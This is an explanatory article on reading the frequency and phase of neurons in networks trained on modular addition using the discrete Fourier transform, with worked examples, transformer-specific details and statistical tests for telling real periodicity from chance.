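# Reading a neuron's frequency and phase from its weights with the discrete Fourier transform

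## What are a neuron's frequency and phase, and where was the pattern found?

Modular addition is addition on a circle of numbers, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Small neural networks can learn this task perfectly. In such a network, the weights that connect a neuron in the middle to the possible input numbers, listed in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, trace a cosine wave. The weights from the same neuron to the possible answers trace a second wave with the same number of cycles. That number is the neuron's frequency, and the position of a wave's crests is that wave's phase. Researchers read off both with the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites any list of numbers exactly as a sum of cosines.

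### The task and the network

The modulus p is the number of positions on the circle. Each input, x or y, is one of the p residues 0, 1, ..., p − 1, and the task is to predict (x + y) mod p, the remainder when x + y is divided by p. For example, when p = 23, the inputs 17 and 9 sum to 26, so the answer is 3. A table of all the answers has p² entries, or 529 when p = 23.

The network receives 17 as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers with a 1 in the position for 17 and a 0 everywhere else. Nothing in this format indicates that 17 is a quantity or that it is next to 18. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that started this line of work, compares the problem to solving a Sudoku, because the network is given part of a table of abstract symbols and has to fill in the blanks.

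The simplest network for the job has one row of hidden neurons between input and output. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used 512 of them and no other moving parts:

f(x, y) = Σ_m ξ_m · σ(θ_m[x] + θ_m[y])

Here θ_m is the list of neuron m's input weights, one for each possible input number, and θ_m[x] is the entry for x. The list ξ_m holds the neuron's output weights, one for each possible answer. The one-hot vectors for x and y pick out the weights θ_m[x] and θ_m[y], and the neuron adds them. An activation function σ turns the sum into the neuron's output, a single number that multiplies every weight in ξ_m. Adding the resulting lists across all neurons gives p scores, called logits, one per answer. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The answer with the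 highest logit is the network's prediction.

The formula has tied input weights, meaning it uses one list for both operands, x and y. Other versions of the network have a separate list for each.

Most experiments use the activation ReLU, σ(s) = max(s, 0), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Theorists often prefer the quadratic activation, σ(s) = s², because it makes the trigonometry exact. When He and colleagues switched a network trained with ReLU to the quadratic activation, its accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With no nonlinearity, σ(s) = s, accuracy fell to 4.1 percent, about what random guessing among 23 answers would give.

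Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers low probability. Many set-ups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then stays large only if the changes that lower the loss keep counteracting the decay.

### A neuron's weights as a curve

A neuron's weights are worth plotting because the inputs are one-hot, which gives the neuron a separate weight for every residue, and each weight can take any value. The list θ_m is then a function on the p residues, which one can plot from 0 to p − 1 and test for repetition. The same holds for ξ_m, with the possible answers along the axis. If the input were the bare number x, a neuron would have only one weight for it, and its response could only be a straight line, that weight times x.

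Nothing in the architecture makes a smooth plot more likely. The analyst puts the numbers in order along the axis, but the network can learn that order, such as 4 coming after 3, only from the sums in its training data. The plot is noise before training, so training must have produced any wave that appears afterwards.

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), an interactive article from Google, shows this happening in a network with 24 neurons and p = 67. The weights look noisy at first. As accuracy on unseen sums improves, each neuron's weights start to form a wave that rises and falls several times across the input numbers 0 to 66.

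For their own network, with p = 23, He and colleagues found that two cosines describe each neuron almost perfectly:

θ_m[j] = α cos(w_k j + φ)

ξ_m[j] = β cos(w_k j + ψ), with w_k = 2πk/p

The frequency k is a whole number and is the same in both lines. The input magnitude α and output magnitude β are the heights of the two waves, and the input phase φ and output phase ψ are angles. Each neuron has its own values of all five.

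For p = 12, we can picture a neuron's weights as bars on a clock face, one at each hour, with negative weights hanging down. At frequency 1 and phase zero, the tallest bar is at 12, and the bars fall to their lowest at 6 before rising again. At frequency 3 and phase zero, there are three crests, at 12, 4 and 8. A larger magnitude makes the crests higher and the troughs deeper. Changing the phase rotates the pattern around the clock. The size of the rotation depends on the frequency, because phase measures a fraction of a cycle, not a number of hours. A phase of −90 degrees moves the crest from 12 to 3 at frequency 1, but only from 12 to 1 at frequency 3.

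Frequencies above p/2 are redundant, since a wave with p − k cycles can have the same values at whole numbers as a wave with k cycles. This leaves 11 frequencies for p = 23 and 56 for p = 113, not counting frequency zero, which is a constant. High-frequency waves are hard to recognize by eye. At p = 23 and k = 9, a cycle lasts about 2.6 residues, so the plotted points zigzag even when they lie exactly on a cosine. The DFT detects these waves as easily as low-frequency ones.

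For example, when p = 23, a neuron with k = 1, both magnitudes 1 and both phases 0 has input weights cos(2π·17/23) ≈ −0.07 for the input 17 and cos(2π·9/23) ≈ −0.78 for the input 9. They add up to −0.84 before rounding. ReLU turns this sum into zero, so the neuron contributes nothing to any answer. The quadratic activation squares it to 0.71, so the neuron adds 0.71·cos(2πj/23) to the logit of each answer j, which is 0.49 for the correct answer, 3, and 0.71 for the answer 0.

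This neuron adds the most to 0, which is the wrong answer, and it would do the same for any other pair of inputs unless its output is zero, because the inputs only set the size of a number that multiplies a fixed list of output weights. No single neuron of this kind can therefore do modular addition. The right answer appears only in the sum over many neurons with different phases, and only because each neuron's output phase ψ matches its input phases. With tied weights, this means ψ is twice the input phase φ.

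### From grokking to single neurons

Researchers found the waves while trying to explain grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a member of the OpenAI team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. The network had already memorized its training examples, which is when engineers normally stop. When the team looked again, the network was also getting unseen examples right. Power and colleagues named this grokking, after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's word for a very thorough kind of understanding. In their most dramatic example, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half.

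The same paper includes an early sign of the structure. When the team projected the output weights of a network trained on modular addition onto a plane, the numbers formed a circle. The team did not work out what computation produced the circle.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (January 2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, does modular addition. The transformer had a single layer and was trained on 30 percent of all pairs of numbers, with a modulus of 113. They applied a Fourier transform to the table of weights through which numbers enter the network and found sizable components at only 6 of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each key frequency, the transformer converts x and y into sines and cosines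 of w_k x and w_k y, then combines these, using trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of w_k(x + y). The logit for an answer c is a sum of terms cos(w_k(x + y − c)), which all peak together when c is the correct answer.

The analysis also found that in 433 of the transformer's 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's output. This result describes the neurons' outputs over all input pairs, not their weights. The strongest evidence came from interventions on the logits. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 percent.

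In the same month, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the problem. His network has two layers, a quadratic activation and separate input weights, and every weight in his solution is the value of a cosine. The phases are random, except that a neuron's two input phases must add up to its output phase. Gromov then trained networks of this design from random weights and found periodic weights whose phases roughly obeyed this constraint. His networks also grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, so how much grokking depends on weight decay varies with the set-up.

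Gromov had shown that cosine weights are one solution. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues gave a reason to expect them in *Where Do Features Come From?* (2023). They proved that if a quadratic network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and separates right from wrong answers by the widest margin possible for the size of its weights, all its weight vectors must be cosines with phases that satisfy Gromov's constraint.

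The most detailed account of individual neurons so far is by He and colleagues (February 2026). They trained on all 529 pairs, which avoids grokking and gives cleaner weights, and studied grokking separately. They assigned an input phase and an output phase to each of the 512 neurons, analysed how one frequency in a neuron outgrows the others from a random start, and derived what the neurons compute together. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports a single frequency per neuron and matching phases, for a generalized form of modular addition.

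However, training does not guarantee that every neuron settles on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a lone ReLU neuron with random starting weights, trained on the full table, has a positive probability of permanently switching off while its weights are still spread evenly over all frequencies. A lone neuron cannot solve the task, so this result does not contradict the findings in wide networks.

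### A test case with a nearly known answer

Modular addition has no practical use for a neural network, but it is useful in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a network performs from its weights and internal activity. A researcher who finds structure in a large language model's weights usually has no independent account of the computation to compare it with. For modular addition, much of that account exists, because the task is exactly defined, every input can be tested, and Gromov's formula gives weights that demonstrably work. If a researcher reads a frequency of 7 from a neuron's weights, they can remove that frequency and see whether the network's answers get worse. They can also build a network with known frequencies and phases and check that their method recovers them.

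Pearce and colleagues compare these small models to the fruit flies of neuroscience, simple enough for researchers to map every connection. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the known solutions as "ground-truth baselines for interpretability research". But Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything that networks now do. Because it is an easy test, failing it is a serious problem for an interpretability method, while passing it is only limited evidence that the method works on other tasks.

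The algorithm that networks use for modular addition is nearly, but not fully, understood. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats it as fully reverse-engineered, but a paper by He and colleagues, written a few months earlier, held that previous work had identified the single frequencies and matching phases without fully explaining how the neurons' contributions combine into a correct answer. Networks also combine the same sines and cosines in different ways, depending on their design and sometimes on their training settings.

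## How does the discrete Fourier transform give a neuron's magnitudes and phases?

The DFT compares a neuron's weights with test waves. For each whole number k, it multiplies each weight by the matching value of a cosine that completes k cycles over the p residues and adds up the products, then does the same with a sine. If the weights contain no wave with k cycles, the positive and negative products cancel and both totals are zero. Otherwise, the combined size of the two totals gives the wave's height, and their signs and relative sizes give its phase.

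### The complex form

Textbooks and software usually pack the two totals into one complex number:

c_k = Σ_j θ[j] · exp(−i w_k j), with w_k = 2πk/p and j running from 0 to p − 1

Here i is the square root of −1, and exp(−i w_k j) is shorthand for cos(w_k j) − i sin(w_k j). The real part of c_k is therefore the cosine total, and the imaginary part is the sine total with its sign reversed. We can plot c_k as a point with its real part on the horizontal axis and its imaginary part on the vertical axis. Its absolute value |c_k| is the point's distance from the origin, and its argument arg(c_k) is the point's angle, measured counterclockwise from the horizontal axis.

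Suppose that a neuron's weights form a perfect cosine, θ[j] = α cos(w_k j + φ). A cosine is half the sum of two complex exponentials, so we can write the weights as

θ[j] = (α/2) exp(iφ) exp(i w_k j) + (α/2) exp(−iφ) exp(−i w_k j)

Multiplying by exp(−i w_k j), as the DFT does, turns the first term into (α/2) exp(iφ). This no longer depends on j, so the p copies add up to (pα/2) exp(iφ). The second term becomes (α/2) exp(−iφ) exp(−2i w_k j). As j runs over the residues, this term visits points spaced evenly around a circle, and they add up to zero. What remains is

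c_k = (pα/2) exp(iφ)

This is a point at distance pα/2 from the origin and at angle φ. Reading it backwards gives the two formulas on which the whole method rests:

α_k = (2/p) · |c_k|

φ_k = arg(c_k)

The cancellation fails only if 2k is a multiple of p, which cannot happen for k between 1 and (p − 1)/2 when p is odd. Experiments on modular addition mostly use odd primes, so the formulas apply unchanged. For a list of even length, the formulas fail at one frequency, half the length. The wave at that frequency alternates between α cos φ and −α cos φ, so one can recover the product α cos φ but not α and φ separately. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, which studied a transformer trained on modular multiplication, transformed lists of 112 entries and found four important frequencies, including 56, half the length.

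Because of the same cancellation, a constant or a cosine at any other frequency between 1 and (p − 1)/2 adds nothing to c_k. So if a neuron's weights are a mixture of several waves, each coefficient measures only one of them.

### The same reading with real cosines and sines

He and colleagues do without complex numbers. They compare each weight vector with p fixed vectors. One is constant, with every entry equal to 1/√p. The others come in pairs, one pair for each k from 1 to (p − 1)/2: a cosine vector with entries √(2/p) cos(w_k j) and a sine vector with entries √(2/p) sin(w_k j). All p vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying the weights entry by entry with one of these vectors and adding up gives a coefficient. If g_cos and g_sin are the two coefficients at frequency k, the magnitude and phase are

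α_k = √(2/p) · √(g_cos² + g_sin²)

φ_k = atan2(−g_sin, g_cos)

The function atan2(v, h) gives the angle of the point with vertical coordinate v and horizontal coordinate h. The arctangent of v/h gives the same angle for opposite directions, because v/h is the same for a point and its reflection through the origin.

These formulas agree with the complex ones. Each coefficient is √(2/p) times the corresponding total, so g_cos − i·g_sin equals √(2/p)·c_k. The two numbers have the same angle, so both sets of formulas give the same phase. The magnitudes also agree, because the magnitude formula multiplies the coefficients by another √(2/p), which makes 2/p in all. The minus sign in front of g_sin comes from expanding the wave α cos(w_k j + φ) into α cos φ · cos(w_k j) − α sin φ · sin(w_k j), so a phase between 0 and π gives a negative sine total.

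He and colleagues number the entries of their vectors from 1 to p, while the complex formula above runs from 0 to p − 1. The results are the same as long as entry p corresponds to residue 0. If the list were shifted by one place, every phase would be off by w_k.

### Why nothing is lost

The complex formula gives p coefficients, from k = 0 to k = p − 1, but for real weights almost half are redundant. At whole numbers j, the angles w_{p−k} j and −w_k j differ by 2πj, a whole number of turns, so c_{p−k} has the same real part as c_k and the opposite imaginary part. A cosine with frequency p − k and phase −φ has the same values at every whole number j as one with frequency k and phase φ. This leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies and c_0, which is the sum of the weights, or p times their mean.

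Counting shows that this is enough. The p weights go in, and one mean, (p − 1)/2 magnitudes and (p − 1)/2 phases come out, again p numbers. From these we can rebuild every weight exactly:

θ[j] = mean + Σ_k α_k cos(w_k j + φ_k), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

As He and colleagues stress in their online explainer, a sum of cosines can represent any list of weights, including the random weights before training, so the discovery is that one cosine dominates the sum after training.

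Because the test vectors are perpendicular, the squared size of the weights also splits up by frequency:

Σ_j θ[j]² = p · mean² + (p/2) Σ_k α_k²

The power share of frequency k measures how well a single wave at that frequency describes a neuron's weights. It is α_k² divided by the sum of the squared magnitudes at all the frequencies. If the share is 0.96, the cosine at that frequency accounts for 96 percent of the variance of the weights. The DFT gives the same magnitude and phase as fitting a cosine at that frequency by least squares, so no other choice of the two would fit better.

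### A worked example with seven weights

For example, when p = 7, a neuron with input weights θ[j] = 1.5 cos(2π·2·j/7 + 0.6) has frequency 2, magnitude 1.5 and phase 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. An analyst sees only the seven weights in the second column below. To test for frequency 2, the analyst multiplies each weight θ[j] by cos(w_2 j) and, separately, by sin(w_2 j), where w_2 = 4π/7 ≈ 1.795.

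| j | θ[j] | cos(w_2 j) | sin(w_2 j) | θ[j]·cos(w_2 j) | θ[j]·sin(w_2 j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.238 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.238 | 0.000 |
| 1 | −1.101 | −0.223 | 0.975 | 0.245 | −1.074 |
| 2 | −0.748 | −0.901 | −0.434 | 0.674 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 1.434 | 0.623 | −0.782 | 0.894 | −1.121 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.623 | 0.782 | 0.068 | 0.086 |
| 5 | −1.483 | −0.901 | 0.434 | 1.336 | −0.643 |
| 6 | 0.550 | −0.223 | −0.975 | −0.122 | −0.536 |
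| Total | 0.00 | | | 4.33 | −2.96 |

The cosine total is 4.33 and the sine total is −2.96, so c_2 ≈ 4.33 + 2.96i. The absolute value of c_2 is √(4.33² + 2.96²) ≈ 5.25, so the magnitude is (2/7) · 5.25 = 1.5. The phase is the angle of c_2, atan2(2.96, 4.33) ≈ 0.6. The real version gives g_cos ≈ 2.32 and g_sin ≈ −1.58, which lead to the same magnitude and phase. The cosine and sine totals are all zero at k = 1 and k = 3, the only other distinct frequencies when p = 7.

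The phase also gives the positions of the crests, which are easy to check by eye. A crest lies wherever w_k j + φ is a multiple of 2π, which here means j ≈ 3.17 and j ≈ 6.67. The two largest weights are at the nearest integer positions, 3 and 0, since 7 wraps around to 0.

A trained neuron's weights never form a single perfect wave, as they do in this example. Suppose the same neuron also had a mean of 0.2 and a small wave of magnitude 0.3 at frequency 1. All seven weights would change, but c_2 would still be 4.33 + 2.96i. The mean would appear only in c_0, as 7 · 0.2 = 1.4, and the small wave only in c_1. The power share of frequency 2 would be 1.5²/(1.5² + 0.3²), or about 96 percent.

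### The procedure

Reading a whole network means repeating this calculation for every neuron, once for the input weights and once for the output weights.

1. Put the weights in order of the residues they belong to, from 0 to p − 1. The DFT looks for repetition along the list, so it depends on the order. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the multiplication network's embedding, the table through which numbers enter it, had no frequency that stood out when its rows were in numerical order. After the rows had been rearranged to suit multiplication, four stood out.

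2. Subtract the mean from each list. This changes none of the coefficients from k = 1 upwards, but without it a neuron with a large mean would seem to have frequency zero, and its power shares would come out too low.

3. Transform the input weights θ and the output weights ξ. In Python, the function `numpy.fft.rfft` returns c_0 to c_{(p−1)/2} with the sign convention used here. It leaves out the factor 2/p, so the analyst has to multiply the absolute values by it. If the network has separate input weights, there are three lists to transform for each neuron.

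4. Find the frequency with the largest magnitude in each list. This is the dominant frequency. Record its power share too, because even random weights have a largest frequency, and only a share well above the level of chance means anything.

5. Check that the input and output weights have the same dominant frequency. They usually do, but not always. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained 151 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Leaving aside neurons whose largest term was the constant, the two frequencies matched in every neuron in 100 of the networks. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons had a mismatch. The remaining 24 had more.

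6. Write down five numbers for each neuron: the frequency k, the input magnitude α and phase φ, and the output magnitude β and phase ψ. If the neuron in the example had output weights 0.8 cos(w_2 j + 1.2), their coefficient at k = 2 would be about 1.01 + 2.61i, and the full reading would be (2, 1.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2). Here ψ is twice φ, as it should be for a neuron with tied input weights that contributes to the right answer.

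7. Sort the neurons into frequency groups, each containing all the neurons with the same dominant frequency. Phases are comparable only within a group, since a phase of 0.6 shifts a wave by a different number of residues at each frequency.

In the small network of He and colleagues, where p = 23, steps 1 to 6 reduce each neuron's 46 weights to five numbers. This can lose information because, although the transform is exact, keeping only the dominant frequency is an approximation. The power share shows how much this approximation leaves out.

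### Finding the weight vectors in a transformer

In the simple network, the two lists can be read directly from the weights. Other networks place several matrices between a number and a neuron, and the analyst has to multiply them together first. The simplest of these networks first turns each number x into a trained vector h_x, its embedding. If a neuron then has one weight for each entry of h_x, its effective input weight for x is the dot product of those weights with h_x. Computing this for x = 0 to p − 1 gives a list of p numbers, and we can apply the DFT to it exactly as we do to θ.

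A transformer adds more steps. It receives a problem as three tokens, x, y and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. Attention then brings the vectors for x and y to the position of the equals sign. Each of its several heads multiplies the vectors by a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, then adds the results, weighted by how much attention the head pays to each token. The hidden neurons are in the next layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its input matrix W_in produces one number for each neuron, and the neuron applies ReLU to that number. Finally, W_out and the unembedding matrix W_U convert the neurons' outputs into logits.

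Yip and colleagues worked with a version in which every head always pays attention 1/2 to x and 1/2 to y. The only nonlinear step before the logits is then the ReLU, and everything on either side of it is matrix multiplication. On the input side, one multiplies out

½ · W_in · (Σ_h W_O^h W_V^h) · W_E

where h runs over the heads. With their p of 59 and 512 neurons, the result is a table with 512 rows and 59 columns, one for each number. Row m is the input weight list θ_m, and the number that reaches neuron m is θ_m[x] + θ_m[y] plus a constant. The input weights are tied, because the same table serves both operands. The constant comes from the equals sign and from the vectors that mark each token's position. It shifts the point at which the ReLU switches on, so it matters for what the neuron computes, but it has no effect on the coefficients from k = 1 upwards.

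On the output side, the product W_L = W_U·W_out is the neuron-logit map. It has a row for each of the 59 answers and a column for each neuron, and column m is the output weight list ξ_m. The logit for an answer is approximately the sum over neurons of each neuron's output times its entry in that answer's row of W_L, as in the simple network.

This is only approximately true because a skip connection carries the attention layer's output past the neurons and straight to the logits. In the networks of Yip and colleagues, this path usually accounted for less than 3 percent of the variance of the logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the skip connection from their transformer, the loss rose almost fourfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, but remained tiny, and the accuracy did not change.

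Yip and colleagues transformed the two tables for their main network and found the same structure as in the simple network. In most neurons, the frequency with the largest magnitude explained over 96 percent of the variance on the input side and over 98 percent on the output side. The neurons fell into four groups, one for each of the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Transforming only the embedding matrix would be quicker, but it gives the frequencies available to the network, not those of a particular neuron. It can also show frequencies that later weights barely contain. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding contained the five key frequencies and one other, but a sum of cosines and sines at the five key frequencies reproduced the neuron-logit map with an error of under 0.55 percent of the map's size.

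The DFT is applied to the neuron-logit map along its rows, which correspond to the answers. *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes on the work of Nanda and colleagues, explains that the transform gives one row of complex numbers for each frequency, with one entry per neuron. The real part of each entry shows how much of a cosine at that frequency the neuron adds to the logits, and the imaginary part shows how much of a sine, up to a sign. Nanda and colleagues found the network's key frequencies from the overall size of each row, which discards the phases. For a single neuron, the magnitude and angle of its entry at its dominant frequency give β and ψ.

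### When attention depends on the input

Most transformers decide for each input where to pay attention. In the one studied by Nanda and colleagues, a head's attention to x was close to

A = ½ + γ (cos(w_k x + δ) − cos(w_k y + δ))

where the size γ, the angle δ and the frequency k are fixed for each head. Two of the heads shared frequency 42, and the other two had frequencies 35 and 52. This formula explained between 97.9 and 99.1 percent of the variation in each of the four heads. The attention to the equals sign itself was negligible, so y received the remaining 1 − A. The swings were large: a head could move nearly all its attention from one number to the other.

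Let v[x] be what a head would pass on to a given neuron if it paid full attention to the number x. With varying attention, the neuron receives A·v[x] + (1 − A)·v[y], which we can rearrange as

½ (v[x] + v[y]) + (A − ½)(v[x] − v[y])

The first part is what constant attention would give, and the DFT can recover its frequency and phase as before. The second part contains products such as cos(w_k x + δ)·v[y], which depend on both numbers at once. A list of p input weights cannot represent such a product, because it assigns each number a fixed value regardless of the other number. If an analyst sets attention to ½ and multiplies out the matrices, the DFT gives a good frequency and phase for the first part but does not reveal that the second exists.

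This matters more for some heads than others. Nanda and colleagues found that two of their model's four heads produced products of this kind, each at a single frequency. The other two had nearly opposite attention patterns and passed on nearly the same vectors, so the varying parts cancelled and the pair mainly amplified the sines and cosines already in the embedding.

One can still study the input side of such a network through its activity. Nanda and colleagues computed each neuron's output for all 12,769 input pairs and fitted it with sines and cosines of x and y at one frequency, including their products. Replacing the outputs of the 433 well-fitted neurons with these fits raised the loss by only 3 percent. This method needs p² values for each neuron instead of p, and it describes the neuron after the ReLU, so it does not give an input phase as directly.

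This problem doesn't affect the output side, because the neuron-logit map is the same for every input. Nanda and colleagues found 44 neurons whose outputs followed frequency 14, and in the corresponding 44 columns of the map, only frequency 14 had a non-negligible magnitude. So when attention varies, k, β and ψ can still be read from the weights, but α and φ describe only part of the neuron's input.

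### When normalization layers intervene

Many transformers also contain normalization layers, which keep the vectors inside the network at a steady size. The usual kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is a linear operation, so one can merge it with the neighbouring matrices. The division is not, because the standard deviation depends on x and y together. If such a layer comes just before the neurons, neuron m receives

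(θ_m[x] + θ_m[y] + constant) / s(x, y)

where s(x, y) is the standard deviation for that pair, plus any fixed offset that the layer has learned. The DFT still finds the frequency and phase of θ_m. But the magnitude no longer says how strongly the neuron responds, since the same weights count for more when s is small. If s itself rises and falls with x and y, it also introduces frequencies into the neuron's input that are absent from its weights.

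For any given pair, s is the same for all neurons, so the layer does not change their relative strengths. Apart from learned offsets, a normalization layer just before the unembedding matrix divides all p logits for a pair by the same positive number, which changes the prediction's confidence but not which answer comes first. Nanda and colleagues avoided these complications by training their transformer without LayerNorm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* copied their design.

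## How can a real frequency be told from chance?

Even random weights have a dominant frequency, so its share of the power must be compared with the share expected by chance. At p = 23, the variance of a list of random weights splits among 11 frequencies, and the largest holds about 27 percent on average, three times an equal share.

### How large a peak random weights produce

Suppose that the p weights are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. The cosine and sine totals at a frequency are then sums of Gaussian numbers, so they are Gaussian too. They have the same variance, and they are uncorrelated because the test waves are perpendicular. The power at that frequency is proportional to the sum of their squares, so it follows an exponential distribution, a standard result that *Significance Tests for Periodogram Peaks* (2007) also uses. The probability that chance alone produces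 a power above a given level therefore falls exponentially as that level rises.

There are m = (p − 1)/2 such powers, all independent. Dividing each by their total gives the power shares. *On the probability of forming polygons from a broken stick* (2021) explains that such shares are distributed like the lengths of the pieces when a stick of length 1 is broken at m − 1 random points, so the expected largest share is the expected length of the longest piece.

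To find it, think of the powers as the lifetimes of m light bulbs that do not age and last 1 year on average. The first bulb fails after 1/m years on average. The others are still as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(m − 1) years, and so on until only one bulb is left, which lasts 1 more year. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) proves in the same way. The lifetimes add up to m on average, and the shares do not depend on the total, so

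expected largest power share = (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) / m

Random weights give their largest frequency an average share of 0.27 at p = 23 and 0.08 at p = 113. The average is high for very short lists, such as 0.61 at p = 7, the length of the list in the worked example.

### Fisher's test

The average does not tell an analyst how unusual a share of, say, 0.5 would be. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the full distribution in 1929. His statistic g is the largest power divided by the sum of the powers, so it is the power share of the dominant frequency. In the form given by Schmidtke and Vetter (2024), in *Testing for unspecified periodicities in binary time series*, the probability that Gaussian random weights have a largest share of s or more is

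P(g ≥ s) = Σ_j (−1)^(j+1) · C(m, j) · (1 − js)^(m−1)

Here j runs from 1 to the largest whole number below 1/s, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j frequencies out of m. The first term, m(1 − s)^(m−1), is the chance that a particular frequency reaches s, multiplied by the number of frequencies. It counts a list twice when two frequencies both reach s, and the later terms correct for that. Above s = 0.5 only one frequency can reach s, so the first term is exact.

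For example, at p = 23 the probability of a share of 0.5 or more is 11 · 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 percent. Fisher recommended using the first term alone to find thresholds, and Schmidtke and Vetter do the same. For a false-alarm rate r, the threshold is

s = 1 − (r/m)^(1/(m−1))

| p | Frequencies m | Average largest share in random weights | 5 percent threshold, one list | 5 percent threshold, 512 lists |
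|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 47 | 23 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 59 | 29 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 113 | 56 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The last column is for testing a whole network. If all 512 neurons in a network with p = 23 had random input weights, about 26 of them would exceed 0.42, and the highest share would typically be about 0.59. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so that the chance of any of the 512 random lists exceeding the threshold is at most 5 percent. Testing the output weights as well doubles the number of tests but raises the threshold at p = 23 only from 0.69 to 0.71.

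Biologists have the same problem when they search thousands of genes for rhythmic activity. *Robust detection of periodic time series measured from biological systems* (Ahdesmäki, Lähdesmäki and colleagues, 2005) describes a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst computes P(g ≥ s) for each of G lists, sorts these p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 · i/G. The first i lists count as periodic. This limits the expected fraction of false alarms among the accepted lists to 5 percent, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. In a trained network, where nearly every neuron has a clear wave, i is close to G, so the procedure is hardly stricter than testing a single list. Bonferroni is safer for selecting neurons whose phases will be read, and it excludes few neurons when most shares are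 above 0.9.

Real starting weights often come from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one, but this matters little because each total adds up many weights. Liu and Shao (2009), in *Cramér Type Moderate Deviation for the Maximum of the Periodogram*, proved that the test stays accurate for long lists under weak conditions on the noise. They also simulated 2,000 series, 100 of which contained a wave with the same variance as the noise. With 50 points per series and a target of 5 percent false alarms among the series accepted as containing a wave, the actual share was between 2 and 3.3 percent for Gaussian noise and three other kinds.

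In the same simulation, the procedure found about 99 of the 100 waves in Gaussian noise when it had 50 points, but only 12 when it had 20. When p is small, such as 23, a neuron can therefore fail the test even though it has a real wave, especially early in training, when the wave is still weak.

To avoid assuming a distribution, an analyst can shuffle a neuron's weights many times and compute the largest share each time. Ahdesmäki and colleagues recommend such permutation tests for data with outliers. Shuffling changes only the order of the weights, so it tests what the DFT is supposed to detect. The network's weights before training are another good baseline.

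### A significant peak can still be a poor description

Fisher's test can reject the hypothesis that the weights are noise, but this does not show that they form a single cosine. For example, weights that rise in a straight line from 0 to 22 would give frequency 1 a share of 0.61 and a p-value below 0.001.

In long lists, even a tiny share can be significant. In MathWorks' MATLAB example *Significance Testing for Periodic Component*, a real but weak wave in 1,000 noisy data points has a share of only 0.038, or less than 4 percent of the variance, but its p-value is about 2 in a million.

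The test can also miss obvious structure. If a neuron at p = 23 has three equally strong waves and no noise, each has a share of 0.33, which is below the threshold of 0.42. *Discrete Fourier Transform Approximations Based on the Cooley-Tukey Radix-2 Algorithm* (2024) describes an extension by the statistician Peter Whittle that tests the second-largest peak after removing the largest from the total. This helps when one strong wave hides a weaker one, but not in this example, because the largest peak has already failed the test. For these reasons, an analyst should report how concentrated the spectrum is as well as whether its peak is significant.

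### Measures of concentration

The power share is the most direct measure. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) call it maximum normalized power in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*. The sum in the denominator must include each frequency only once. If it runs over all complex coefficients from k = 1 to p − 1, a perfect cosine gets a share of 0.5, because c_k and c_{p−k} have equal power.

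Other papers report the variance explained by one frequency, which for a list of weights equals the power share. The sum θ[x] + θ[y] that enters a neuron with tied weights has the same share if the variance is taken over all p² input pairs, because x and y then vary independently. The share differs for the neuron's output because the ReLU changes the shape of the wave, so the 85 percent threshold that Nanda and colleagues applied to outputs is not comparable with a share computed from weights.

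He and colleagues track concentration during training with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), a measure from physics. For a list of coefficients ν_1, ν_2, ..., it is

IPR = Σ ν_i⁴ / (Σ ν_i²)²

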